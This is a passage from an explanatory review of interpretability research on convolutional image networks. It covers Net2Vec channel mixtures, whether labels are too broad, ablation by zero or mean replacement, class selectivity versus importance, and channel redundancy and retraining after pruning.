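A union of detections treats every channel in the set equally. Net2Vec (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) instead learns a weight for each channel and each concept, using the dataset built for Network Dissection. It does this for segmentation (marking the pixels that show a concept) and classification (deciding whether an image contains the concept).

For segmentation, the method first turns each activation map into zeros and ones. The value *b* is 1 where the activation exceeds Network Dissection's threshold and 0 elsewhere. At each position, the predicted mask is

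mask = σ(*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *wₙbₙ*)

where σ is the logistic function, *n* is the number of channels and the *w*s are the weights. The prediction is "concept" wherever the mask exceeds 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero. Using one channel alone amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and every other channel a weight of 0, so the comparison between a single channel and a mixture is fairly direct.

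Training looks for the weights that maximise the total, over all pixels, of

α × mask × label + (1 − α) × (1 − mask) × (1 − label)

The label is 1 for pixels on the concept and 0 elsewhere. α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the image on average, α is 0.95, so a pixel on the concept counts 19 times as much as one in the background. Without this weighting, the program could do well on small objects by marking no pixels.

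Fong and Vedaldi call this objective a cross-entropy, but their printed formula lacks the logarithms of a standard cross-entropy. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), who reuse the objective in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that without the logarithms, training can get stuck on suboptimal weights.

The simpler classification version takes a weighted sum of the channels' mean scores, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid function σ. To count the channels needed, Fong and Vedaldi followed Agrawal and colleagues in keeping only the channels with the largest weights and learning new weights for them.

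Mixtures of channels improved average performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labelled images. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the mixture matched or beat the best single channel for 76 per cent of concepts in segmentation and 88 per cent in classification. The exceptions are weak evidence for single-channel codes. Of the 133 concepts for which the best single channel did better in classification, 103 appeared in at most 20 training images, too few to learn 256 weights reliably.

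The gain was larger, a factor of five to six, in networks trained without human labels, for example by tracking objects through video. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that these networks spread the concepts over more channels. This fits the result for AlexNet's last hidden layer, where fine-tuning on a set of labels made single units much better at recognising those labels.

The number of channels at which performance stopped improving depended on the task and the type of concept. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance levelled off at about 50 channels for most types, but at about 15 for scenes such as bedrooms and streets. Segmentation of parts and materials got worse beyond 8 channels. A perfectly trained mixture could have given the extra channels zero weight, so the peak partly reflects how hard it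 is to learn the weights.

### Is a bicycle one feature?

All of these counts start from a human label, and the label may cover several features. A bicycle has wheels, a frame and handlebars, and it looks different from the front and from the side. Even if the layer had one dedicated channel for each of these parts and views, a classifier would still need many channels to recognise bicycles. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, acknowledges that classifiers restricted to a few units cannot easily distinguish features in superposition from a broad feature that is really a collection of narrower ones.

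A classifier can give two channels equal weight both when each channel fully carries a narrow feature and when only their combination identifies the object. Suppose channel 5 responds to bicycles seen from the side and channel 9 to bicycles seen from the front, and each outputs 1 when it responds and 0 otherwise. A classifier can add the two outputs and answer "bicycle" if the total is at least 1. Now suppose instead that both channels respond to every bicycle, but channel 5 also responds to spectacles and channel 9 to garden gates. The classifier can still add the outputs, but it should answer "bicycle" only if the total is 2, because neither channel alone distinguishes a bicycle from the other object it responds to.

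The search by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accepted every detection by every member of a set, so it could not require two channels to respond together. Adding a channel could improve a set only if it covered different cases, as the two views do. The counts therefore reflect how varied a part looks more than whether the code is distributed. The researchers interpret them similarly, as evidence that different channels respond to different appearances of the same part.

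They also found signs that the labels themselves were too broad. Two annotators, asked to name what each channel responded to, often wrote "belly" or "back" for animals, where the dataset had only "torso". For bottles, they named the neck, shoulder and base, which were all labelled "body" in the dataset. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also breaks down an object class, grouping the units that a ResNet-50 uses for "ox" by concept, and three of them fall under "horns". Those three units could respond to different shapes of horn, in which case "horns" is also too broad, or they could be near-duplicates.

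The weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned for classifying "bedroom" closely resemble those for "headboard" and "bed", with similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The weights for "dog" resemble those for "muzzle" and "paw". The classifier could be recognising a bedroom by its bed, but most photographs of headboards are also photographs of bedrooms, so the "bedroom" and "headboard" classifiers learned from many of the same images and would probably have similar weights anyway.

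Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though. "Red" is a very narrow label and "bedroom" a very broad one, yet colours took 128 channels in segmentation while scenes took only about 15 in classification. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but if breadth were all that mattered, scenes should need more channels than colours. Colours were also the main exception to the rule that deeper layers represent concepts better. A plausible explanation is that many deep channels are slightly sensitive to colour and few are devoted to it, which would make colour a distributed feature in that layer.

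The count probably also depends on which other classes the classifier has to rule out. Recognising cows took 100 channels in the original AlexNet and recognising cats took 20, but cows probably don't look five times as varied as cats. PASCAL VOC also contains sheep and horses, and Fong and Vedaldi found a channel in AlexNet that responds to the torsos of all three farm animals. Such a channel helps to find farm animals but not to tell a cow from a sheep, so the classifier needs other channels to distinguish them. In a dataset without sheep or horses, the count for cows might be much lower.

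### Splitting the label

Researchers could repeat the count for narrower labels to test whether a high count reflects a broad label or a distributed code. If recognising bicycles takes 35 channels, but side views take only three and front views three others, the original count mostly reflected the variety of bicycles. If each view takes the same 35 channels, the code is distributed, at least at that level of detail. A side view still contains wheels and a frame, so the labels may have to be narrower still. Researchers could also check how each added channel changes the classifier's errors. Adding a channel for a new view should help the classifier detect bicycles it had missed, while adding a channel from a distributed code should mostly remove false alarms.

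Mikriukov and colleagues ran the closest recent test (first published in 2023, revised for journal publication in 2025). They learned a separate set of weights for each image, rather than one set per concept, to pick out the object from its background, and then grouped similar sets together. In YOLOv5, a convolutional network that locates objects, the weights for "car" fell into groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. Convolutional classifiers showed only the near and mid-distance groups. "Truck" included vans, pickups and semi-trailers. The labels therefore break up into narrower groups, although some of the grouping may come from the backgrounds, because the weights for each image depend on them too.

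They then compared how well different mixtures marked the pixels of people, vehicles and animals. These are the average overlap scores in the last layer tested of each of their three convolutional networks:

| Network | One channel | 16 channels | All channels | All channels, weights for the best-matching group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
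| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Using all the channels instead of 16 helped far more than splitting the label. With 16 channels, the score was only about 60 to 65 per cent of the score with all channels, whereas Fong and Vedaldi had found that 16 were enough for objects in AlexNet. The procedure may explain part of the difference, since Mikriukov and colleagues set the other weights to zero, apparently without learning new weights for the remaining 16.

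A mixture of all the channels can already include some channels for near cars and others for distant ones, so separate weights may add little even if each group has its own dedicated channels. The comparison therefore can't establish that the breadth of the label matters little. A better test would be to measure the score for near cars alone with one channel or with 16. If 16 channels did as well as the whole layer on near cars, most of the gap in the table would come from the breadth of the label.

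Nobody appears to have published that figure for convolutional channels, though counting units is still in use as a method. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) tested how well the top one or five units identify classes in six image datasets, but its units are directions found without labels, and it tests each class as a whole.

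## What does a network lose when one channel is removed?

If a classifier can detect bicycles from three channels, those channels carry information about bicycles. The network may never use that information, because its later layers have different weights from the classifier's. Researchers ablate channels to find out what the network depends on.

Researchers remove a channel by fixing its output at a single value, usually zero, for every position and every image, while leaving the other channels alone. They then compare the network's accuracy on labelled test images with that of the intact network, both overall and for each class. They don't retrain the network before testing it, because retraining could let the other channels adapt to the removal.

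If every class has the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in accuracy for each class. An overall drop of 1 point can therefore mean that every class lost 1 point, or that one class in ten lost 10 points and the rest lost nothing.

Accuracy can also miss damage. Suppose the network gives "dog", the correct answer, a score of 9 and "fox", its closest rival, a score of 6. If removing the channel lowers the "dog" score to 7, the network still answers correctly, but its margin shrinks from 3 to 1. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which removes autoencoder features rather than channels, therefore records the correct class's score, its margin over the strongest rival and the share of images for which the network's answer changes. The main studies of single channels mostly report accuracy or the loss,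 the measure of error that training minimises.

### Zero or the mean?

Zero isn't necessarily a neutral replacement for a channel's output. Each filter in the next layer adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted sum of the channels' outputs. If one channel's output is replaced with a constant *c*, it contributes *c* times its weight for every image. Deleting the channel and adding that amount to the bias would give the same result. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows this for ordinary linear layers. The choice of *c* therefore determines how far the next layer's bias shifts.

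The main alternative to zero is the channel's mean output. Two invented channels, with one output each for 100 images, show how much the choice can matter:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0 for 90 images, 10 for 10 images | 9 for 50 images, 11 for 50 images |
| Mean | 1 | 10 |
| Average squared change if replaced by zero | 10 | 101 |
| Average squared change if replaced by the mean | 9 | 1 |
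| Images with no change if replaced by zero | 90 | 0 |
| Images with no change if replaced by the mean | 0 | 0 |

The average squared change follows a simple rule:

average squared change = variance + (mean − *c*)²

The mean always gives the smallest value, because it makes the second term zero. Channel B's value barely varies between images, but replacing it with zero causes a large change because the next layer was trained with an input of about 10. An experimenter who used zero could conclude that channel B carries important information when it carries very little.

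If the network's outputs depend linearly on a channel, replacing the channel with its mean changes those outputs less, in mean squared error, than replacing it with any other constant. Asiaee gives the remaining error as the channel's variance times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. By this estimate, removing a channel in this way has little effect if the channel hardly varies or if the next layer gives it little weight. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) shrinks networks by removing units with low variance and adding their mean contribution to the next layer's bias.

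Evci (2018) had already argued in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* that replacing a unit's output with its mean should do less damage than replacing it with zero. But he had doubts about networks that use tanh, a function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A tanh unit's outputs may be mostly near these two extremes, in which case the unit almost never produces its mean value.

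In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared fixing removed channels at zero with fixing them at their means, calculated separately for each position in the map. They removed increasing numbers of channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using the means did considerably more damage than using zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

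They do not explain the result, but channel A suggests a possible reason. After ReLU, many channels output zero for most images, so the next layer often receives zero when a feature is absent. Channel A never outputs its mean of 1. Setting it to 1 changes its output for the ten images that activate it almost as much as setting it to zero does, and also slightly changes its output for the other 90. If dozens of channels are set to their means at once, the next layer receives weak signals for dozens of features in every image. The comparison involved removing many channels, so the result may not hold when channels are removed one at a time.

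In language models, replacing a component's output with zero generally does more damage than replacing it with its mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing too aggressive, and explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later components into states they do not normally enter. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement value deletes what the component conveyed about the input and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

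They tried this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences in which the model has to supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, the damage with the best constant was 11 per cent of the damage with zero and 33 per cent of the damage with the mean. At least 89 per cent of that component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information. These components are not channels, and they have no ReLU at their output that would make zero a natural resting value, so the percentages probably don't carry over to convolutional networks. The distinction between the two sources of damage still applies there, and a large drop after zero ablation is more convincing if it also appears with another value. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), another study of language models, uses zero for its main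 experiments and then repeats them with the mean.

### Do selective channels matter more?

If a network recognises dogs with the help of a channel that responds mainly to dogs, removing that channel should make the network perform worse. Morcos and colleagues tested whether this holds in general by measuring the class selectivity of each unit or channel, removing it, and recording how much the loss on test images rose. They used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

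Selectivity predicted importance poorly. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 would mean that units ranked the same on both. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ResNet-50, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing others. The results were much the same for mutual information, which also takes into account channels that carry some information about many classes.

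Part of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance could come from mixing layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while removals did more damage in early layers than in late ones, which would produce a negative correlation overall even if the two were unrelated within each layer. But when Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, though none in the later ones.

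They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that trying to understand networks through such units, or through images optimised to activate them, might be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This limitation matters because a channel in an early layer that responds only to vertical edges would have very low class selectivity but could still be essential.

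The overall loss also understates how much selective channels matter. If a channel matters for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image in that class.

### The channel that detects beds

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), who included some of the researchers behind Network Dissection, replied within months with results for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Their best-known example is unit 115, a channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Its top images show beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

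These figures are compatible because the overall drop is an average over 365 equally large classes:

0.2 points × 365 classes = 73 class-points

That is enough for about five classes to lose 15 points each while the other 360 lose nothing. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for 38 of the 73. In terms of photographs, the test set had 200 per class, or 73,000 in all, and the network got about 146 fewer right. Of the photographs it lost, 46 were youth hostels and 30 were bedrooms. (Because of rounding, the total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110 class-points, and any class that gained accuracy would leave room for larger losses elsewhere.)

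Removing other channels had effects similar to removing unit 115. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also affected fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

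Chance alone will make the worst-hit of 365 classes lose some accuracy, even if the removed channel has no special connection with that class. Suppose a removal randomly turns 4 per cent of the answers in every class from right to wrong and another 4 per cent from wrong to right. With 200 photographs per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 6 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test photographs per class, it would lose about 13. The drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be explained by chance, but a drop of just over 10 points is weaker evidence of a special connection than it seems, especially on ImageNet.

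A comparison in the same study deals with most of this problem. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are mixtures of all the layer's channels, by rotating the layer's axes at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating everything back. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, this harmed the worst-hit class less than removing a real channel did. Since the worst-hit class was picked out in both cases, the difference must come from the channels themselves.

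The study also confirmed what Morcos and colleagues had found. Removing channels with low class selectivity tended to reduce overall accuracy more, while removing highly selective channels tended to reduce accuracy more in the worst-hit class. Both can be true, because losing 1 point of accuracy in each of 200 classes lowers overall accuracy more than losing 50 points in a single class. The dispute was therefore mainly about how to define a channel's importance. The per-class results are much more useful for judging whether a feature is localised in a channel, because an average over hundreds of classes hides most of the effects of removing a specialised channel.

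Even so, it is hard to predict which class removing a channel will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the worst-hit class from a channel's properties, using three copies of the network, and tested it on the channels of two other copies. It was right for 38.1 per cent of channels using their selectivity for each class, and for 38.7 per cent using their overlap with labelled concepts. Guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time, so these properties are informative. Some of the program's errors must be due to chance, since the worst-hit class is itself uncertain when several classes lose similar amounts.

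The damage also depended on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values during training, reduced the damage to the worst-hit class and left the network's accuracy about the same. Dropout, which discourages the network from relying on any one channel by switching channels off at random during training, also reduced this damage, but accuracy fell by 2 per cent. Dropout in the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing a channel there, but increased it in the layer before. Two networks can therefore recognise bedrooms about equally well but differ in how much they depend on a single channel.

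### Snow, mountains, trees and houses

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) started from a class and looked for the channels it depends on. They took a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place and removed each of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, one at a time. The four channels whose removal most harmed recognition of ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

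They then removed channels in groups. To prevent lucky picks from inflating the results, they ranked the channels on training images and measured the damage on other images:

| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
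| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column is not comparable with the figures for unit 115. It comes from a two-way test, "ski resort or something else", in which both answers count equally, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50 per cent. If the network rarely mistakes other places for ski resorts, a score of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises about 63 per cent of them. By the same reasoning, it recognises about 28 per cent after the loss of four channels and 7 per cent after the loss of 20. (The calculation doesn't work for the last row, because a network that has lost 492 channels probably makes many more false alarms.)

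The other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its score to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network can therefore tell a class from the rest almost as well with just those 20 channels, 4 per cent of the layer, and can hardly do so without them.

This is good evidence that the network depends on a small set of channels for each class, but other classes use those channels too. Removing the 20 ski-resort channels lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, which adds up to about 255 points summed across all classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so most of the loss came from other classes. This makes sense if the channels respond to snow and trees, which also appear in many other kinds of place.

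Bau and colleagues found that channels important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than channels important to one class or none. This helps explain why class selectivity predicted importance so poorly. A channel that responded only to trees would respond to images of parks, gardens, streets and many other places. If it responded equally to half of the 365 classes and not at all to the rest, its selectivity index would be only about 0.33, which is not highly selective by the standards of Morcos and colleagues, even though the channel responds to only one feature.

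### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network loses, but it can't show whether the network could have learned to do without selective channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also point out, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, that if several channels carry the same information, removing any one of them may have little effect and make the information look unimportant. They therefore changed the training instead, by adding a term to the quantity that the network minimises:

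total loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean is taken over the channels in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selective channels, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of the network for each setting.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. Without the penalty, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its normal level lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

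Rewarding selectivity was harmful from the smallest value they tried. In the ResNet-18, accuracy eventually fell to about 25 per cent.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single channels to mixtures of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by comparing penalised networks with ordinary ones, using a method that ignores rotations of a layer's axes. They found larger differences than between networks trained with the same penalty. They also searched each layer for the most selective mixtures of channels, and these too became less selective as the penalty increased. Both checks ignore any constant added to a channel's output, so the results are also evidence against the possibility that channels lowered their selectivity index simply by becoming more active for every image.

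In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixtures were about equally selective whatever the penalty, so the selectivity there may well have moved from channels to mixtures. Researchers most often look for object detectors in these layers.

The results show that a network can classify images well without strongly class-selective channels. But they don't overturn the finding about beds. A network trained under a penalty might recognise bedrooms using 30 weakly selective channels, while the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues examined still relies heavily on unit 115. Even networks with the same accuracy may differ in whether a feature is localised. The penalty also had little bearing on channels for things like trees, which can respond to a single feature without being selective for any one class.

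Selective channels also seem to matter more at some stages of training than at others. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50s as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then fell in all but the last of the network's four groups of layers. In the first three groups, removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones, but the difference was smaller early in training. In the last group, removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

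When Ranadive and colleagues penalised class selectivity from the start of training, the networks ended up significantly less accurate. Starting the penalty after five passes through the training data made little difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that the selective channels in early layers are left over from earlier in training, when the whole network relied on crude shortcuts. This would explain why removing a channel that responds strongly to one class can have almost no effect.

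### Does a class-specific drop identify the feature?

A large drop in accuracy on one class after a channel is removed is good evidence that the trained network depends on that channel to recognise some images of the class. It is much weaker evidence that the channel carries only the feature its top images suggest.

Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. If other channels also respond to cauliflowers and can make up for the loss, removing channel 1660 might harm only the network's recognition of clocks, and the channel would look as if it detected only clocks. It would also look that way in a network trained on classes that do not include cauliflowers or anything served with them.

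Accuracy drops in several unrelated classes don't prove that a channel is polysemantic. One of the channels that Zhou and colleagues removed from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to trade signs on a white background. Accuracy fell most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering on a plain surface. A list of affected classes doesn't show whether the channel detects one feature that they all share or several different features.

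A channel can be important to a class without responding to anything typical of it. Suppose a channel responds to plain walls and lowers the network's score for "living room". Without it, the network will mistake some bedrooms for living rooms, and accuracy on bedrooms will fall. Bau and colleagues report that the important channels were mostly more active for the classes that depended on them, so this is probably not the usual case. Still, a channel should not automatically be named after the class whose accuracy drops most when it is removed.

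Removing a channel can also raise accuracy for some classes. If the network answers "bedroom" less often, it will make fewer mistakes on images it used to confuse with bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains and found no meaningful pattern in them. A clearer example comes from *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, where switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop. A gain like this means that the channel or neuron contributed to some wrong answers, but it may still have been useful.

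Recent work tries to link channel removal more closely to a feature. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) starts with one photograph of a Birman cat whose tail was marked by hand. It ranks a layer's channels by how much of their content falls on the tail when projected back onto the photograph. Removing channels in this order while the network processed other Birman photographs changed its answers systematically, so the ranking carried over to those photographs. This links the channels to a region of the image, but the test still measures whether the network recognises a Birman, not whether it has stopped detecting the tail while still detecting other features, such as the blue eyes.

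The loss of a feature is easier to measure directly in a network that produces images. Bau and colleagues also examined a generator, a convolutional network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches. They picked the 20 channels in one layer that best matched trees and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53 per cent, while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the generator filled in the walls and windows behind it.

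Removing these 20 channels had a more specific effect than a drop in accuracy, because it removed more than half of the tree area and left the other objects in place. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so the 20 channels did not represent the whole feature. In a generator trained on kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a channel that matched windows, but large windows appeared in some pictures when that channel was inactive.

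## Why can a network manage without so many of its channels?

If removing a channel that responds to dogs' ears barely lowers a network's accuracy, the later layers may be ignoring the channel, or they may be using it but also getting enough information about ears from other channels to manage without it. Accuracy falls only slightly in both cases, so an experimenter can't use the size of the drop to distinguish them.

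### Unused channels and copies

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if a weighted sum of other units in its layer can reproduce its activity. They proved that a network can have either kind without the other. Their constructions are easy to follow with invented numbers. Say a narrow network has one channel with output *u*, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. There are several ways to add a second channel and still get 2*u*:

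| Second channel | Weights on the two channels | Result | Result without the second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first | 2 and 0 | 2*u* | 2*u* |
| Copy of the first | 2 and 0 | 2*u* | 2*u* |
| Copy of the first | 1 and 1 | 2*u* | *u* |
| Copy of the first | 51 and −49 | 2*u* | 51*u* |

An experimenter who removes only the second channel can't tell the top two rows apart. In the bottom row, the second channel is an exact copy, but removing it makes the result 25 times too large. A large loss therefore doesn't prove that the feature is missing from the other channels.

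Casper and colleagues also trained networks at between a quarter and four times their normal width. In almost every case, doubling the width more than doubled the number of units of each kind. The mix of the two kinds varied with the size of the initial random weights. However, Casper and colleagues removed individual positions in the activation maps rather than whole channels, so their results don't show how many channels a network can lose.

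Units can be redundant without being exact copies. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that the last hidden layer of a wide convolutional network tends to split into groups of neurons that carry the same information, each with its own independent noise. If ten neurons form a group, the noise in their average has a tenth of the variance of the noise in one neuron. Removing one of the ten raises this to a ninth, an increase of 11 per cent, and leaves the signal unchanged, so the loss of any one neuron has very little effect even though each carries the feature.

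Groups of near-copies appeared only in networks that were trained with regularisation, which discourages overfitting, and trained until they made no errors on the training images. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) attributes the higher accuracy of wider networks to averaging over more of these near-copies. It also describes a test that keeps a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer and deletes the rest.

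### Removing channels in groups

Removing channels together can distinguish between the two explanations. If either of two channels is enough to recognise ears, removing one won't lower accuracy, but removing both might lower it by 10 points. If the later layers use neither channel, removing both won't lower accuracy.

All the channels in a layer receive the same input from the layer before, so removing one doesn't change the others, and any substitute in the same layer must already have been active. But later layers can react to the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies this kind of self-repair in language models by removing a main group of components and then measuring which others have become important. Some have little effect in the intact model but a strong effect once the main group is gone.

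Removing parts of a network one at a time can understate their importance as a group. Kousar and Zia (2026) measured this effect in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* by removing whole blocks from MambaVision, an image classifier that combines convolution, attention and a third kind of layer. In the smallest version, removing one of the six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, or about 3 points if the six separate effects are added together. Removing all six at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points.

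A larger disturbance might do disproportionate damage whatever the blocks compute, so Kousar and Zia also applied disturbances of the same size with the channels shuffled. For all six blocks together, the loss was then 7.8 points, so most of the 20.6 points lost in the real removal came from losing what the blocks had computed. For single blocks, the shuffled disturbances did almost as much damage as the real removals, so the small losses from single removals mostly reflected how sensitive the network was to any disturbance at that place. A block is much larger than a channel, so these figures don't carry over to single channels, but the same control would be useful there.

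Researchers can't test every group of channels, since a layer with 256 channels has 32,640 pairs alone, so they need a rule for choosing which channels to remove together. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups, based on a unit's average activity and how much more strongly it responded to a given class than to others. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

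Removing the group of channels that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage in all four networks tested (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. The rank of "junco", a kind of bird, fell by no more than 60 places in any layer. Removing selective but less active groups did much less damage, which may help explain why selectivity alone was such a poor predictor of the damage from removing single channels.

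Part of this pattern could come from replacing activations with zero, which is a larger change for a very active unit. But the size of the change can't explain everything in AlexNet and VGG16, where few of the other groups mattered, including very active ones that weren't selective. In MobileNetV2, very active groups were important more generally.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each group of units. These classifiers could identify a class both from units that responded strongly to it and from units that responded much more strongly to the other classes. Removing the units that preferred other classes had no effect on the network's own recognition of the class, so a newly trained classifier can use information that the network itself does not use.

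### What retraining hides

Engineers who shrink a network by removing channels usually retrain it afterwards, which often restores most of the lost accuracy. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) notes that networks almost regain their original accuracy after losing up to half of their filters. It also found that removing filters at random works as well as choosing them by the best criteria of the time. This recovery doesn't show that the removed channels were unimportant, because the same reasoning would make both halves of a randomly divided network unimportant.

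A better explanation is that the surviving channels change during retraining. *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning* (2018) illustrates this with images optimised to activate one surviving filter, generated after every 100 steps of retraining. When the network was pruned by the size of its filters' weights, the pattern in these images changed dramatically. This is only one filter, but it fits a result from *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* (2021), which ranks filters by importance. Before retraining, accuracy depended heavily on whether the least important filters were removed first. After retraining, reversing the order lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Retraining therefore erases much of the evidence about which channels the original network relied on.

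An apparent exception comes from Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neurons" to mean single weights, not channels. They ranked all of a network's weights by absolute value and divided them into tenths. They then set one tenth to zero, kept it there, and retrained the other weights for 20 passes through the training images.

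The networks regained their accuracy after losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without that tenth, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The abstract gives a much smaller loss, of 10 to 20 per cent. Removing a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent caused the permanent damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top tenth.

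Chen and colleagues caution that they have no estimates of how much the results vary, and that the networks may have had too little capacity left. Lack of capacity seems unlikely to explain accuracy at chance level. LeNet, a small network in the same study, learned CIFAR-10 and stayed above chance even without the top tenth of its weights. A ResNet-18 with 90 per cent of its weights is still far larger than LeNet.

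Batch normalisation may be a better explanation. It gives each channel a learned scale factor, which usually starts at 1, while most convolutional weights are much smaller. ResNet-18 has 4,800 scale factors among about 11 million weights (0.04 per cent), and ResNet-50 has 26,560 among about 23.5 million (0.11 per cent). These percentages are close to the range where the damage occurred. LeNet normally has no batch normalisation. Chen and colleagues exclude biases from their ranking but don't mention scale factors. If the ranking included them, the experiment held most channels at constant values, which would explain why retraining failed. The result would then be weak evidence about large weights in general.

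### Four channels or nine-tenths of a layer

The findings of two studies seem to conflict on how many channels a network can do without. Removing about four channels was enough to change an answer in one study, but a network in the other remained almost as accurate after losing 90 per cent of its last layer.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, looked for the channels behind a single answer. Their measure, conductance, starts with a black image and gradually fades in the photograph. At each step, it takes the change in a channel's output and multiplies it by the effect of that output on the score of the predicted class:

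conductance = Σ (change in the channel's output × effect of that output on the score)

The sum runs over all steps and all positions in the activation map. The conductances of all the channels in a layer add up to the difference between the scores for the photograph and the black image.

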